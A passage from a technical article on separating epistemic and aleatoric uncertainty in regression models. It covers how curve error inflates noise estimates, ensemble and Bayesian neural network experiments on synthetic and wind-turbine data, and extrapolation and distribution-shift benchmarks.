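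Jiménez and colleagues also point out that neither the β-weighted loss nor a warm-up period in which only the mean is trained changes this formula. Either one can still reduce the error indirectly by producing a better curve.

For an ensemble, averaging the formula over the members gives

average of the vₜ = σ² + (f − M)² + variance of the mₜ,

where M is the average of the members' means. Suppose the true height is 7, the noise variance is 1, and three members predict 4, 5 and 6. Their variance heads learn 10, 5 and 2, which average 5.67. Of this, 1 is noise, 4 is the squared error of the average curve, and 0.67 is the members' disagreement. The epistemic part is also 0.67, so the total of 6.33 counts the disagreement twice. The expected squared error of the average forecast is only 5. Most of the error in the curve ends up in the noise estimate because the members share it, and the epistemic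 part measures only how much they differ.

### A straight line through a parabola

The smallest example needs no neural network. Let the true relationship be y = x² plus noise of variance 0.01, with the N inputs spread evenly from −1 to 1 as in the earlier straight-line example. The modeller fits a straight line. By symmetry the best line is flat, at a height of 1/3, and its average squared error is

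1/5 − (1/3)² = 4/45 ≈ 0.089.

The next table uses the average squared residual as the noise estimate in the exact formula for the epistemic variance. All figures are averages over the training inputs.

| N | Noise estimate | Epistemic estimate | Actual squared error of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.092 | 0.018 | 0.086 |
| 100 | 0.099 | 0.0020 | 0.089 |
| 1,000 | 0.099 | 0.00020 | 0.089 |
| 10,000 | 0.099 | 0.000020 | 0.089 |

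The noise estimate settles at ten times the true value, and the epistemic estimate goes to zero even though the fitted line stays wrong. About 90% of the estimated noise would disappear if the modeller added x² to the model, so that part is not aleatoric under the definition used here.

The total variance, 0.099, is correct on average, so comparing it with the average squared error on new cases would reveal no problem. But it is wrong at most individual inputs. The expected squared error is 0.454 at x = 1, 0.121 at x = 0 and only 0.01 near x = 0.58, where the line crosses the parabola. A variance head added to this fixed line would learn those values and predict strongly heteroscedastic noise, although the real noise is the same everywhere.

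A flexible network can approximate the parabola, so as the training set grows, its error shrinks and its noise estimate falls towards the true value. In the earlier local-average example, with noise variance 1, the expected squared error of the curve was 0.027 at N = 100 and 0.0007 at N = 10,000. This error raises the noise estimate by the same amount.

### Underfitting inflates the estimate and overfitting deflates it

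The derivation above assumed a new outcome. A training outcome has already influenced the curve, which adds a third term. Averaged over training sets,

squared residual = σ² + squared error of the curve − 2 × covariance of the noise and the fitted height.

An underfitted curve hardly responds to the noise, so the covariance is small and the second term inflates the estimate. In the extreme case of overfitting, the curve passes through every training point, so its error is exactly the noise. The second term and the covariance then both equal σ², and the sum is σ² + σ² − 2σ² = 0. For a correctly specified straight line, the net effect is the factor (1 − p/N) derived earlier.

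Underfitting raises the noise estimate and overfitting lowers it, but both errors usually shrink as the training set size N grows. An estimate that falls with N therefore suggests that the network underfitted the small training sets, and one that rises suggests that it overfitted them.

Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) explain in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* why overfitting is so damaging to a variance head. Once the residual at a training point is near zero, the gradient of the loss with respect to the variance v is about 1/(2v). This gradient is positive, so each training step lowers v, and it grows as v shrinks, so v falls faster and faster. In their experiments on molecules, photographs of faces and house prices, networks trained in the ordinary way often ended with variances near zero everywhere. The variances were often still ranked correctly, however, and multiplying them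 all by one factor, fitted on held-out cases, restored their scale.

The strength of the weight penalty affects which distortion occurs. In *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023) trained many networks with different penalties on the mean and on the variance. At one extreme, the mean passed through every point and the estimated noise vanished. At the other, the mean was a flat line and the variance head fitted all the variation as noise. When the penalties were weak, a small change in them flipped the network from one state to the other.

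Training time has a similar effect. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) describes an experiment in which networks classified points from two interleaved crescents after 100 epochs (passes through the training set), whatever the size of the set. Networks trained on fewer points learned a simpler boundary and gave higher estimates of aleatoric uncertainty. A smaller set means fewer weight updates per epoch, so those networks had trained less. The researchers then made the number of epochs inversely proportional to the size of the training set.

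The problem shows up clearly in chemistry, where some outcomes have no noise. Tolloso, Bacciu and Bonati (2026), in *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models*, trained ensembles of ten networks to predict the energies of molecules. The energies came from quantum-mechanical calculations, which give the same answer every time. The true aleatoric uncertainty was therefore zero, but the networks' variance heads still gave estimates above zero.

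Tolloso and colleagues first trained a network on 50,000 energies from a method that takes little compute and then on 5,000 from an accurate one. During the second stage, the noise estimate fell to between a tenth and a hundredth of the squared error on unseen molecules. They argue that the variance head learned to match the shrinking residuals on the training molecules and predicted similarly small variances for molecules on which the errors had not shrunk. If so, the "aleatoric" output estimated how well the network fitted its training set.

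### Ways to reduce the leak

Held-out cases remove the covariance term, because their noise played no part in fitting the curve. Jordahn and colleagues freeze a trained network and fit only the variance on held-out data, using information from all of the network's layers. On one molecular energy, this gave a better likelihood than ordinary training with a rescaled variance, even with only 200 held-out molecules. The fitted variance still includes the squared error of the curve, so it is a good estimate of the total squared error but overstates the noise.

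Zhang and colleagues try to remove part of that error. They estimate the noise in each outcome separately, under the constraint that the estimates average to zero. In their derivation, this reduces the leak from the curve's average squared error to the variance of the curve's error over the inputs, so any constant offset disappears. This would not help with the line through the parabola, whose error already averages zero. They also describe applying the constraint within segments of the data. By the same derivation, using ten equal segments would reduce the leak in that example from 0.089 to about 0.004, because the line is consistently too high or too low within most segments.

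The noise variance can be estimated without a fitted curve from two independent outcomes at the same input. The true height cancels in their difference, leaving ε₁ − ε₂, and half the square of this difference averages σ². In the parabola example, this estimate would average 0.01. Like training on pairs, the method requires two outcomes at the same input.

### A synthetic test with known noise

Chen and Yu measured the leak on the process described earlier, y = x sin x + xz + ε, where the average noise variance is 3.093 if the network is given only x. They generated five data sets with inputs between 0 and 10 and trained on 100, 300, 500 and 1,000 cases from each. They used the same number of weight updates at every size so that differences in training time would not affect the comparison.

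They compared three methods, all using small networks with two hidden layers of 32 units. The first, Bayes by Backprop, is a variational method. The second, Monte Carlo DropConnect, resembles Monte Carlo dropout but switches off individual connections instead of whole units, here with a fixed probability of 0.01. The third was a deep ensemble of five networks.

The next table gives averages over the test inputs and the five data sets. The last column is the sum of the true noise, the epistemic estimate and the squared error of the average curve. According to the formula for ensembles, the noise estimate should equal this sum.

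| Method | N | Noise estimate | Epistemic estimate | Squared error of the average curve | Predicted noise estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes by Backprop | 100 | 11.10 | 0.44 | 8.88 | 12.42 |
| | 300 | 3.67 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 3.54 |
| | 500 | 3.76 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 3.52 |
| | 1,000 | 3.27 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 3.31 |
| DropConnect | 100 | 3.50 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 3.95 |
| | 300 | 3.58 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 3.70 |
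| | 500 | 3.85 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 3.64 |
| | 1,000 | 3.62 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 3.58 |
| Deep ensemble | 100 | 3.33 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 4.05 |
| | 300 | 3.71 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 3.91 |
| | 500 | 3.32 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 3.25 |
| | 1,000 | 3.19 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 3.32 |

Model error inflated the noise estimate most for Bayes by Backprop with 100 cases. The fitted curve missed the height of the last peak, and the network predicted a wide band of noise there. Its noise estimate was 3.6 times the true value. Its epistemic estimate was the lowest of the three methods because the sampled curves were close together, but they were all wrong in a similar way, and the squared error of their average was about 20 times that estimate. With 1,000 cases, the curve fitted the peak and the noise estimate fell to 3.27.

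With 300 or more cases, the prediction is within 0.25 of the noise estimate in all nine rows. At 100 cases, the estimate is below the prediction for all three methods. Overfitting, which is most likely when cases are few, would be expected to cause a difference in this direction, but Chen and Yu did not test this explanation. Jiménez and colleagues, using a different synthetic curve, also found that ensembles overestimated the noise where the curve was hard to learn.

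The ensemble's estimates fluctuate as the training set grows. Its noise estimate rises from 3.33 to 3.71 before falling, and its epistemic estimate is lowest at 500 cases and nearly doubles at 1,000. Much of this variation may be due to chance. The epistemic estimate at 100 cases has a standard deviation of 0.92 across the five data sets, larger than its average of 0.63, and the noise estimate at 300 cases varies almost as much.

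At 1,000 cases, DropConnect's epistemic estimate was nearly four times the ensemble's, yet the three methods' forecasts had almost the same continuous ranked probability score (0.903 to 0.911). This score measures how well a whole predictive distribution matches the outcomes, and lower is better. As with evidential regression, a good forecast score is weak evidence that a method has correctly split the uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts.

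### The effect of the loss weighting

The three methods in that comparison also used different values of β, the exponent in the β-weighted loss: 0 for Bayes by Backprop, 0.4 for DropConnect and 0.5 for the ensemble. Some of the difference between them may come from this choice. Chen and Yu therefore ran each method with β = 0, 0.5 and 1 on the same 500 cases. The ensemble was the most sensitive:

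| β | Noise estimate | Epistemic estimate | Squared error of the average curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.44 | 1.08 | 1.59 |
| 0.5 | 3.32 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 3.32 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With β = 0, the ordinary Gaussian loss, the ensemble's curve was poor and its noise band became too wide beyond x = 5. At x = 10 the predicted standard deviation was about 4, compared with a true value of about 3. Setting β to 0.5 removed most of the excess by improving the curve. This is consistent with the point by Jiménez and colleagues that the weighting does not change the formula.

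Raising β from 0 to 1 lowered the noise estimate from 3.76 to 3.21 for Bayes by Backprop and from 3.80 to 3.52 for DropConnect. Both methods matched the true noise curve most closely at β = 1 but had their best forecast scores at β = 0.5. For the ensemble, raising β from 0.5 to 1 doubled the epistemic estimate and left the forecast score practically unchanged.

### Wind-turbine records: the estimate rises

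Chen and Yu then used the operating log of a real turbine, with one record every ten minutes through 2018. The network estimated the current power from the current wind speed and from the power and wind speed over the previous 100 minutes. They trained on 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of 39,511 cases and tested on 4,979 later ones. The next table shows the results for an ensemble of five networks. Power is expressed as a fraction of 3,600 kilowatts, and the variances and squared errors are in thousandths.

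| Share of records | Noise estimate | Epistemic estimate | Mean squared error | Outcomes inside the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.49 | 0.125 | 0.95 | 92.1% |
| 25% | 0.79 | 0.130 | 0.84 | 93.2% |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.092 | 0.79 | 93.9% |
| 100% | 1.16 | 0.078 | 0.76 | 95.5% |

With ten times as many records, the members agreed more closely and forecast more accurately, but their noise estimate more than doubled. A turbine's true noise is unknown, but it can't exceed a forecast's expected squared error. With 100% of the records, the noise estimate was about one and a half times the squared error, so it was too high for the test period. With 10%, the total variance was only 65% of the squared error, so the forecasts were overconfident on average.

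The other methods behaved differently. DropConnect's noise estimate fell slightly up to 50% of the records and then rose by 38%. Bayes by Backprop's estimate fell from 1.73 to 0.97 at 25% of the records and then rose to 1.27.

This experiment changed two things at once. Chen and Yu set the same limit on epochs at every size, so the networks with ten times the records could make about ten times as many weight updates. To separate the effects, they trained ensembles on 10% and on 100% of the records from identical starting weights and compared them after the same number of updates. The noise estimates, again in thousandths, were:

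| Updates per network | 10% of records | 100% of records |
|---|---|---|
| 9,300 to 12,400 | 0.54 | 1.29 |
| 61,800 to 123,600 | 0.30 | 1.18 |

More records raised the noise estimate in all five repetitions at both training lengths, so the rise was not due to chance. Longer training lowered the estimate, by nearly half with 10% of the records and by about a tenth with all of them. The drop was larger with 10% because further training then roughly halved the squared error on the training records but hardly changed it on other records from the same period. The variance heads learned from the smaller training residuals, and the 90% intervals contained only 86.7% of the test outcomes.

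Longer training can also shrink the epistemic estimate without new data. For Bayes by Backprop on 10% of the records, Chen and Yu raised the limit from 800 to 3,200 epochs. The epistemic estimate fell to about a 47th of its value, close to the estimate from all the records. The forecast score improved from 0.0159 to 0.0106, but the share of outcomes inside the 90% interval fell from 95.2% to 85.5%. The average negative log-likelihood, which heavily penalises outcomes far outside a narrow forecast, rose from −2.2 to 13.4. A fall in epistemic uncertainty between two training sizes is hard to interpret unless the researchers also report how long each network trained.

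### Strain measurements: the estimate falls

In *Real-Time Structural Health Monitoring with Bayesian Neural Networks*, the noise estimate moves in the other direction. The study reconstructs the strain (local stretching) across a carbon-fibre specimen from 12 gauges. It summarises the strain field with eight patterns, and the network learns one noise value for the strength of each pattern. The researchers trained the network on 300, 500, 700 and 900 samples per experiment.

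All eight values fell. The first fell only from 0.025 to 0.023, but the other seven fell by a fifth to a third, for example from 0.047 to 0.032 for the third pattern. Most of the decrease came between 300 and 500 samples.

The researchers call the changes marginal, and negligible above 500 samples, and conclude that the estimate fits the definition of aleatoric uncertainty as independent of N. That conclusion seems too generous for the smaller sizes. One would expect a fall of a third if the noise values at 300 samples included error in the fitted relationship. The noise mapped over the whole specimen also shrank with more data, which the researchers attribute to the patterns themselves, since they recomputed them for each training size. Training time may also have contributed, because the larger sets gave more weight updates if every run used the study's usual 300 epochs.

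### More cases or more inputs

The changes so far are all errors in estimating a fixed quantity, the true noise, but measuring an additional input changes the true noise itself. As shown earlier, an extra input can never raise the average true noise, and in the synthetic process observing z lowers it from 3.093 to 0.090. Chen and Yu's proposition holds not only for squared error but for any proper scoring rule, meaning a score on which no forecast does better on average than the true distribution.

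To test whether the estimates follow, Chen and Yu trained on the same 500 cases with and without z:

| Method | Noise estimate, x only | Noise estimate, x and z | Epistemic estimate, x only | Epistemic estimate, x and z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes by Backprop | 3.76 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| DropConnect | 3.85 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Deep ensemble | 3.32 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The noise estimate fell for every method on every data set. Only the ensemble reached the true value of 0.090. DropConnect's estimate was still nearly six times the true value, so the overestimate is larger relative to the true noise when that noise is small.

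The epistemic estimates also fell, although a model with more inputs is usually harder to learn. They probably fell because z removed 97% of the noise variance, and less noisy outcomes determine the curve more precisely.

Chen and Yu made the same comparison on the turbine records, using all the training cases. Starting from 100 minutes of past power, they either extended the power history to six hours or added wind speed. Adding wind speed cut the noise estimate by 63% for the ensemble, 59% for Bayes by Backprop and 48% for DropConnect. Part of this reduction comes from including the wind speed at the moment being estimated, which a forecaster working ten minutes ahead would not have.

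With the longer history, the ensemble's noise estimate stayed the same, while the estimates from Bayes by Backprop and DropConnect rose by 11% and 13%. By the proposition, the extra history cannot have raised the average true noise, so the increases must come from the fitting. The effect of wind speed on the epistemic estimates also varied by method. They fell for the ensemble and Bayes by Backprop but rose by 15% for DropConnect, even though DropConnect's forecasts improved.

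Wind speed improved the forecasts most where the turbine's power depends most steeply on it. Winds of 6 to 12 metres per second made up 38% of the test cases but accounted for 82% to 88% of the reduction in squared error. At 15 to 20 metres per second, where typical output hardly changes with speed, the forecast error barely changed.

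## What happens outside the training range

If a turbine's records stop at a wind speed of 20 metres per second, they cannot show how wrong a forecast at 25 would be. Many models still give a higher epistemic uncertainty at 25 than at 15. The size of the increase depends on the modeller's assumptions: the type of curve, the prior and the fitting method. Two models that fit the same records equally well can therefore give very different uncertainties just outside the range of those records.

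In a standard Bayesian model, the posterior over the weights depends only on the training cases, so a new input does not change it, however unusual that input is. Slavutsky and Blei (2025) point this out in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, but their conclusion that the new input does not affect the predictive uncertainty either is too strong. In the earlier straight-line example with ten cases, the same posterior gives an epistemic variance of 0.4 at x = 1 and 30.1 at x = 10. But the variance grows as a constant plus a multiple of x², a pattern the modeller fixed by choosing a straight line before seeing any data.

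### Gaussian processes return to their prior

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over curves. The modeller chooses an average curve, usually zero everywhere, and a kernel, which gives the covariance between the heights of a randomly drawn curve at any two inputs. With most kernels, this covariance shrinks as the inputs get farther apart, so the heights at nearby inputs are almost equal and the heights at distant inputs are almost independent. If the noise is Gaussian, the posterior has an exact formula.

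Suppose the prior mean is 0, the prior variance is 1, the noise variance is 0.1 and the kernel is exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between two inputs. There is a single observation. The update formula for one more case in straight-line regression applies here too, with the kernel as the covariance, and gives

epistemic variance at distance d = 1 − exp(−d²) / 1.1.

The predicted height is exp(−d²/2) / 1.1 times the observed outcome. For an observed outcome of 2:

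| Distance from the observation | Epistemic variance | Predicted height |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 1.82 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

At a distance of 3, the observation has almost no influence, so the model's prediction is nearly the same as its prior. The variance never exceeds 1. This limit is appropriate only if the true curve stays within a few units of zero.

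The kernel also determines how quickly the variance reaches the limit. In the more general kernel exp(−d²/(2ℓ²)), the length scale ℓ controls how far an observation's influence extends. At a distance of 2, the epistemic variance is 0.98 for ℓ = 1, 0.67 for ℓ = 2 and 0.29 for ℓ = 4. With many observations, the modeller can estimate ℓ from how quickly the curve varies inside the training range, but must assume that the curve varies equally quickly outside it.

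### ReLU networks continue as straight lines

Many neural networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs max(0, a) for an input a. In a network with one input, the network's curve has a kink wherever a unit switches on or off, and is straight between kinks. The outermost pieces have no end, as *Exactness at Inference* (2026) notes, so the curve continues as a straight line beyond the last kink in each direction.

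Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that ReLU networks soon become almost linear outside the training range. They trained networks on curved relationships and fitted straight lines to the predictions outside that range, and the lines explained more than 99% of the variation in every case. For very wide networks with two layers, they also proved that the slope approaches its final value at a rate of one over the distance from the origin. The ReLU networks extrapolated quadratic, cosine and square-root curves badly, but they extrapolated linear relationships well, provided that the training inputs covered all directions from the origin.

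In an ensemble of such networks, the epistemic variance outside the range depends on how much the members' slopes differ. Suppose three members make the same prediction at the last kink and have slopes of 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2 beyond it. At a distance t past the kink, the variance of their predictions is 0.027t², which is 0.03 at t = 1 and 2.67 at t = 10. If all three slopes were 2.0, the variance would be zero at any distance.

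A tanh unit levels off for large inputs, so the predictions of a tanh network level off too, and the spread of an ensemble of these networks stops growing. A decision tree splits the inputs into regions and predicts a constant in each, so outside the training range it keeps predicting the constant of the outermost region.

| Model | Prediction far from the data | Epistemic variance far from the data |
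|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Same line | Grows with x², without limit |
| Gaussian process with a shrinking kernel | Prior mean | Levels off at the prior variance |
| Ensemble of ReLU networks | Average of several lines | Grows with the squared distance if the slopes differ |
| Ensemble of tanh networks | Constant | Levels off |
| Ensemble of trees | Constant | Stays constant |

### Networks that agree on the wrong line

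Chen and Yu tested extrapolation with their synthetic process, y = x sin x + xz + ε, giving the networks only x. They trained on 1,000 cases with x between 0 and 10, then predicted y for x between 10 and 15. All three methods (Bayes by Backprop, DropConnect and the deep ensemble) used ReLU networks.

The true curve falls steeply at x = 10, reaches its lowest point near x = 11.1 and then climbs to a peak of about 14.2 at x = 14.2. The fitted curves of all three methods kept falling. On average, these curves disagreed more than they did inside the training range, as they should. But near the peak, the squared error of the average curve was larger than the epistemic estimate. The central 90% intervals contained only 29.8% to 34.5% of the outcomes, and some of those outcomes probably came from the first fifth of the test range, where the true curve was still falling.

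The extra disagreement was not enough because the members' slopes at the edge were too similar. At x = 10 the true curve is at −5.4 with a slope of −8.9. A straight line with that slope reaches about −43 at x = 14.2, which is 57 below the peak. For an error of 57 to lie within two standard deviations of the spread, the members' slopes would need a standard deviation of about 7. The training cases near x = 10 prevent the slopes from varying that much, because every member has to follow the curve there. More cases near the edge would bring the slopes closer together and shrink the epistemic estimate outside the range, but would hardly change the error at the peak. A fall in epistemic uncertainty with N can therefore be misleading for forecasts beyond the data.

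Ensemble members usually share an architecture, a loss and a training set, so they tend to extrapolate in the same way. Their disagreement is a warning outside the training range only when they happen to extrapolate differently, as Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) note in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*.

Many papers support a new method with a plot in which the uncertainty band widens outside the training range. In *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping*, for example, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) train on the curve x³ between −4 and 4 and show wider bands outside that range. The band should widen there, but how much it widens also matters. A network that continues x³ from x = 4 with the correct slope of 48 predicts 160 at x = 6, where the true value is 216. A band could become ten times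 as wide as the noise and still not contain the true value.

### What the variance head predicts out there

In Chen and Yu's process, the noise variance is 0.09x² + 0.09 at every x, including outside the training range, so it is 20.3 at x = 15. The variance head was not trained on any outcomes there, so its prediction is extrapolated, as the mean is.

In a ReLU network, the raw output of the variance head also becomes a straight line. The function that turns this output into a positive variance then determines the result. The softplus function, which Chen and Yu used, leaves large values almost unchanged, so the variance grows in a straight line. If the head predicts the logarithm of the variance, as Kendall and Gal recommend, the variance grows exponentially. Suppose that both types of head have learned the correct variance and the correct slope at x = 10:

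| x | True noise variance | Softplus head | Logarithmic head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 15 | 20.3 | 18.1 | 24.5 |
| 20 | 36.1 | 27.1 | 65.8 |

The training data cannot show which column is closer to the truth. If the noise decreases towards the edge of the training range, both heads will continue the decrease beyond it, and the predicted noise will shrink towards zero where the forecast is least reliable.

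The variance head learns from the model's errors on the training data, so its estimate includes the error from a poorly fitted curve within the training range. It has no errors to learn from outside that range. In the extrapolation test, neither the epistemic nor the aleatoric part of the predicted variance could account for the peak the model missed.

### Gaps between clusters

A training range can also have a gap, for example when a laboratory measures only at low and high temperatures. A Gaussian process handles this case well because its epistemic variance rises in the gap. With the kernel and noise from the one-point example and observations at −2 and 2, the epistemic variance is 0.09 at each observation and 0.97 midway between them.

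Monte Carlo dropout cannot reproduce this in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, whatever the training procedure. If dropout acts only on the hidden units, the variance of the prediction is

Var(w₁) max(0, a₁(x))² + Var(w₂) max(0, a₂(x))² + … + Var(b),

where wᵢ is the randomly switched output weight of unit i, aᵢ(x) is the fixed linear function that feeds the unit, and b is the constant term. Each term is zero on one side of a kink and a rising parabola on the other, so it only ever bends upwards. The sum does too, and a curve that only bends upwards can never be higher between two points than at the higher of the two. If the variance is 0.09 at both observations, it is at most 0.09 in the middle, where the Gaussian process gives 0.97.

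*On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* proves this and a similar limit for variational methods that give each weight an independent Gaussian. For these methods, the variance between two points on either side of the origin is at most the sum of the variances at those points, or 0.18 in the example. Exact inference in straight-line regression also gives a variance that only bends upwards, so this property is a fault here only because the network's exact posterior lacks it.

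Foong, Li and colleagues (2019) demonstrated the effect in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*. They trained a network with 50 hidden units on two separate clusters of noisy points from a sine wave. When they approximated the posterior with independent Gaussian weights, the error bars in the gap between the clusters were about as narrow as those at the data. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate way of sampling the posterior, and the linearised Laplace approximation both gave much wider bars there.

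Their explanation resembles the earlier example of a straight line with independent intercept and slope. A curve can vary in the gap and still pass through both clusters only if a change in one weight compensates for a change in another. Independent weights cannot do this, so any uncertainty that widens the bars in the gap also worsens the fit at the data. *Generalized Variational Inference in Function Spaces* (2022) also attributes the overconfidence to the approximation, because a very precise calculation of the posterior removes it.

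*On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* proves that adding a second hidden layer lets both approximations match any continuous mean and variance curve as closely as desired. In its experiments, however, training did not find these solutions. The standard deviation between two clusters was often about ten times too small, and adding layers did not help. Even when training started from weights that gave the right uncertainty in the gap, that uncertainty disappeared as training continued.

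Using the uncertainty to choose which cases to measure caused serious problems. The researchers started with five cases from a ship-engine data set with 14 inputs, then added 50 more one at a time, each time choosing the case with the highest variance. The table below compares the resulting errors with those from adding random cases. A model that always predicted the average would have an error near 1.

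| Method (one hidden layer) | Highest variance | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior of an infinitely wide network | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Independent Gaussian weights | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.69 | 0.22 |

The inputs formed clusters, and the method with independent weights repeatedly chose cases on the outside and never sampled the clusters closest to the centre. With four hidden layers, choosing by variance was about as good as choosing at random for both approximations.

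Ordinary benchmarks cannot reveal this weakness because they hold out cases at random, which leaves no gap in the training data. Foong and colleagues created gaps by sorting standard data sets along one input at a time and holding out the middle third. Networks with independent Gaussian weights had been among the best on the random splits, but on two of the data sets with gaps they failed about as badly as an ordinary network with no weight uncertainty. The linearised Laplace approximation was the only method that did well on the random splits and also avoided such failures.

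### Features that hide the distance

Distances between raw inputs mean little for images, so many methods first train a network to turn each input into a list of features. They then measure how far a new case's features are from those of the training cases, for instance with a Gaussian process. Training only favors features that help predict the training outcomes, so the features may not reflect an input that hardly varied in the training set. A case with an extreme value of that input then has the same features as a familiar case. This is called feature collapse, and it leads the Gaussian process in the one-point example to give the case a variance of 0.09 instead of 1.00.

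Slavutsky and Blei name two methods that address the problem by preserving distances. One, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process, limits how much each layer's weights can stretch the difference between two inputs. This helps when combined with residual layers, which output x + h(x), where h is a small network. If h can stretch a difference by at most a factor c, with c below 1, then the outputs for two inputs are at least 1 − c times as far apart as the inputs, so different inputs always give different outputs.

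The guarantee prevents complete collapse but may still leave the model far too confident. With c = 0.5 in each of three layers, a distance of 3 may shrink to 0.375, where the variance in the one-point example is 0.21. The method nonetheless did well when Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) compared 17 methods in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*.

Preserving every distance also has a drawback, because some differences between inputs do not affect the outcome. A new serial number on a turbine, for example, should not make its power forecast less certain. Slavutsky and Blei therefore let the prior depend on the new input and train the model on many small samples of the training set, whose inputs vary by chance from sample to sample. The model can then learn which differences matter, but the samples never contain inputs from beyond the training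 range.

### Tests on real shifts

Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, tested ten methods that predict a number from an image. They adjusted each method's 90% intervals to contain 90% of the outcomes in a validation set. On new images of the same kind, the intervals still contained almost exactly 90% of the outcomes. One task was to count cells in synthetic microscope images. When the training images showed 50 to 150 cells and the test images showed 1 to 200, the intervals from an ensemble of five networks with variance heads contained only about 59% of the true counts.

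Six data sets had realistic shifts, such as satellite images from other countries or tissue samples from another hospital. None of the five methods that forecast every case reached 90% coverage on any of them. Coverage was between 82% and 89% on the satellite images and, for most methods, only 55% to 70% on the tissue samples.

Gustafsson and colleagues also let the models withhold a prediction when an image's features were unlike those in the training set. In the cell-counting task, this raised the coverage of a single network from about 54% to 89%. The network made predictions for 54% of the cases, close to the expected share, since counts from 50 to 150 make up about half of the test range. The method hardly helped on real images. When estimating the volume of a heart chamber, the network made no prediction for 29% of the cases, but coverage rose only from 73% to 75%. The reason is unclear,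 though the researchers suggest that real images may need a better model of which features are familiar.

Lawal and colleagues compared 12 methods on seven engineering data sets. In five, every test case lay outside the training range, such as concrete older or a ship faster than any in the training set. In the other two, the test conditions differed from the training conditions in another way. The next table gives the average coverage of 95% intervals over all seven data sets, and their width as a share of the outcome's full range.

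| Method | Coverage without shift | Coverage under shift | Width under shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 93% | 70% | 0.56 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 65% | 0.31 |
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Variational weights | 96% | 54% | 0.29 |
| Boosted trees, noise estimate only | 88% | 40% | 0.15 |

The methods that include epistemic uncertainty lost less coverage than the boosted trees, which do not, but all fell far short of 95%. The methods extrapolated differently on data about the heating needs of buildings. They were trained on buildings with up to 25% glazing and tested on buildings with 40%, where the average need was 25.4 kilowatt-hours per square metre. A forest of decision trees predicted 22.8, the value it had learned at 25%. The deep ensemble continued the trend and predicted 24.5. The Gaussian process returned towards its prior mean and predicted 21.9, with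 a wider interval.

The Gaussian process's success depended on the kernel. On the ship-engine data, the type of kernel used in the one-point example gave intervals that covered every test case but were useless because they were twice as wide as the full range of the outcome. Choosing the kernel on held-out training data led to one that assumes rougher curves, and coverage fell to 80%. On the heating data, the same procedure raised coverage from 8% to 48%. Across all the tuned methods, improvements on held-out training data were almost uncorrelated with improvements under the severe shifts (correlation 0.04).

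The deep ensemble's intervals were usually wider where its forecasts were worse, with a median rank correlation of 0.65 between interval width and error, but they were still too narrow. Multiplying all the widths by one factor could restore coverage, but finding the right factor requires outcomes from the new region. Lawal and colleagues did not test whether a factor estimated from the training range would work.

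One method gave no forecast when too few held-out cases resembled the new one. On the five data sets with true extrapolation, it gave none for 98% of cases on average. This is reasonable, since no finite interval can have a guarantee there, but it leaves the engineer without a forecast.

The two remaining data sets show a problem that even a perfect measure of distance from the training data would not solve. In one, cheap sensors estimated carbon monoxide on an Italian street, and models trained on data from before December 2004 were used through the winter. For any single input, at most 1.6% of the winter readings lay outside the training range, but cold weather and ageing had changed the relationship between the sensor signals and the gas. The Gaussian process's intervals covered only about 71% of the outcomes, among the worst of the methods, although it had been among the best at covering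 outcomes beyond the training range. Its intervals widen with distance from the training inputs, and the winter inputs were close to those.

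## What counts as the right answer on a synthetic problem

The Gaussian process's coverage of about 71% on the winter sensor readings shows that its intervals were too narrow, but not which part of the variance was too small, because nobody knows the true noise of a street sensor. To find out, researchers generate synthetic training cases from a curve f(x) and a noise variance σ²(x) that they choose, then compare a method's output with those choices. The noise estimate should equal σ²(x) at every input, but the epistemic estimate has no such definite target, because the remaining uncertainty about f depends on which training cases were drawn, and researchers disagree about how to measure it.

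### The standard problems

Most toy problems have a single input, so that a plot can show the whole curve.

| Problem | Curve | Noise | Training inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic | x³ | Standard deviation 3 | −4 to 4 |
| Cubic with separated noise | x³ | Standard deviation rising from 0 at −2 to 20 at 2, no noise elsewhere | −4 to 4 |
| Growing sine | x sin x | Variance 0.09x² + 0.09 | 0 to 10 |
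| Uneven sine | sin(1 / (5(x + 0.16)³)) | Variance x⁴ | 0 to 1, mostly above 0.5 |
| Sine with gaps | sin x + 0.05x | Standard deviation 0.05 or 0.25, depending on the region | Separate stretches |
| Line | mx | Standard deviation 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1 | 0 to 10 |

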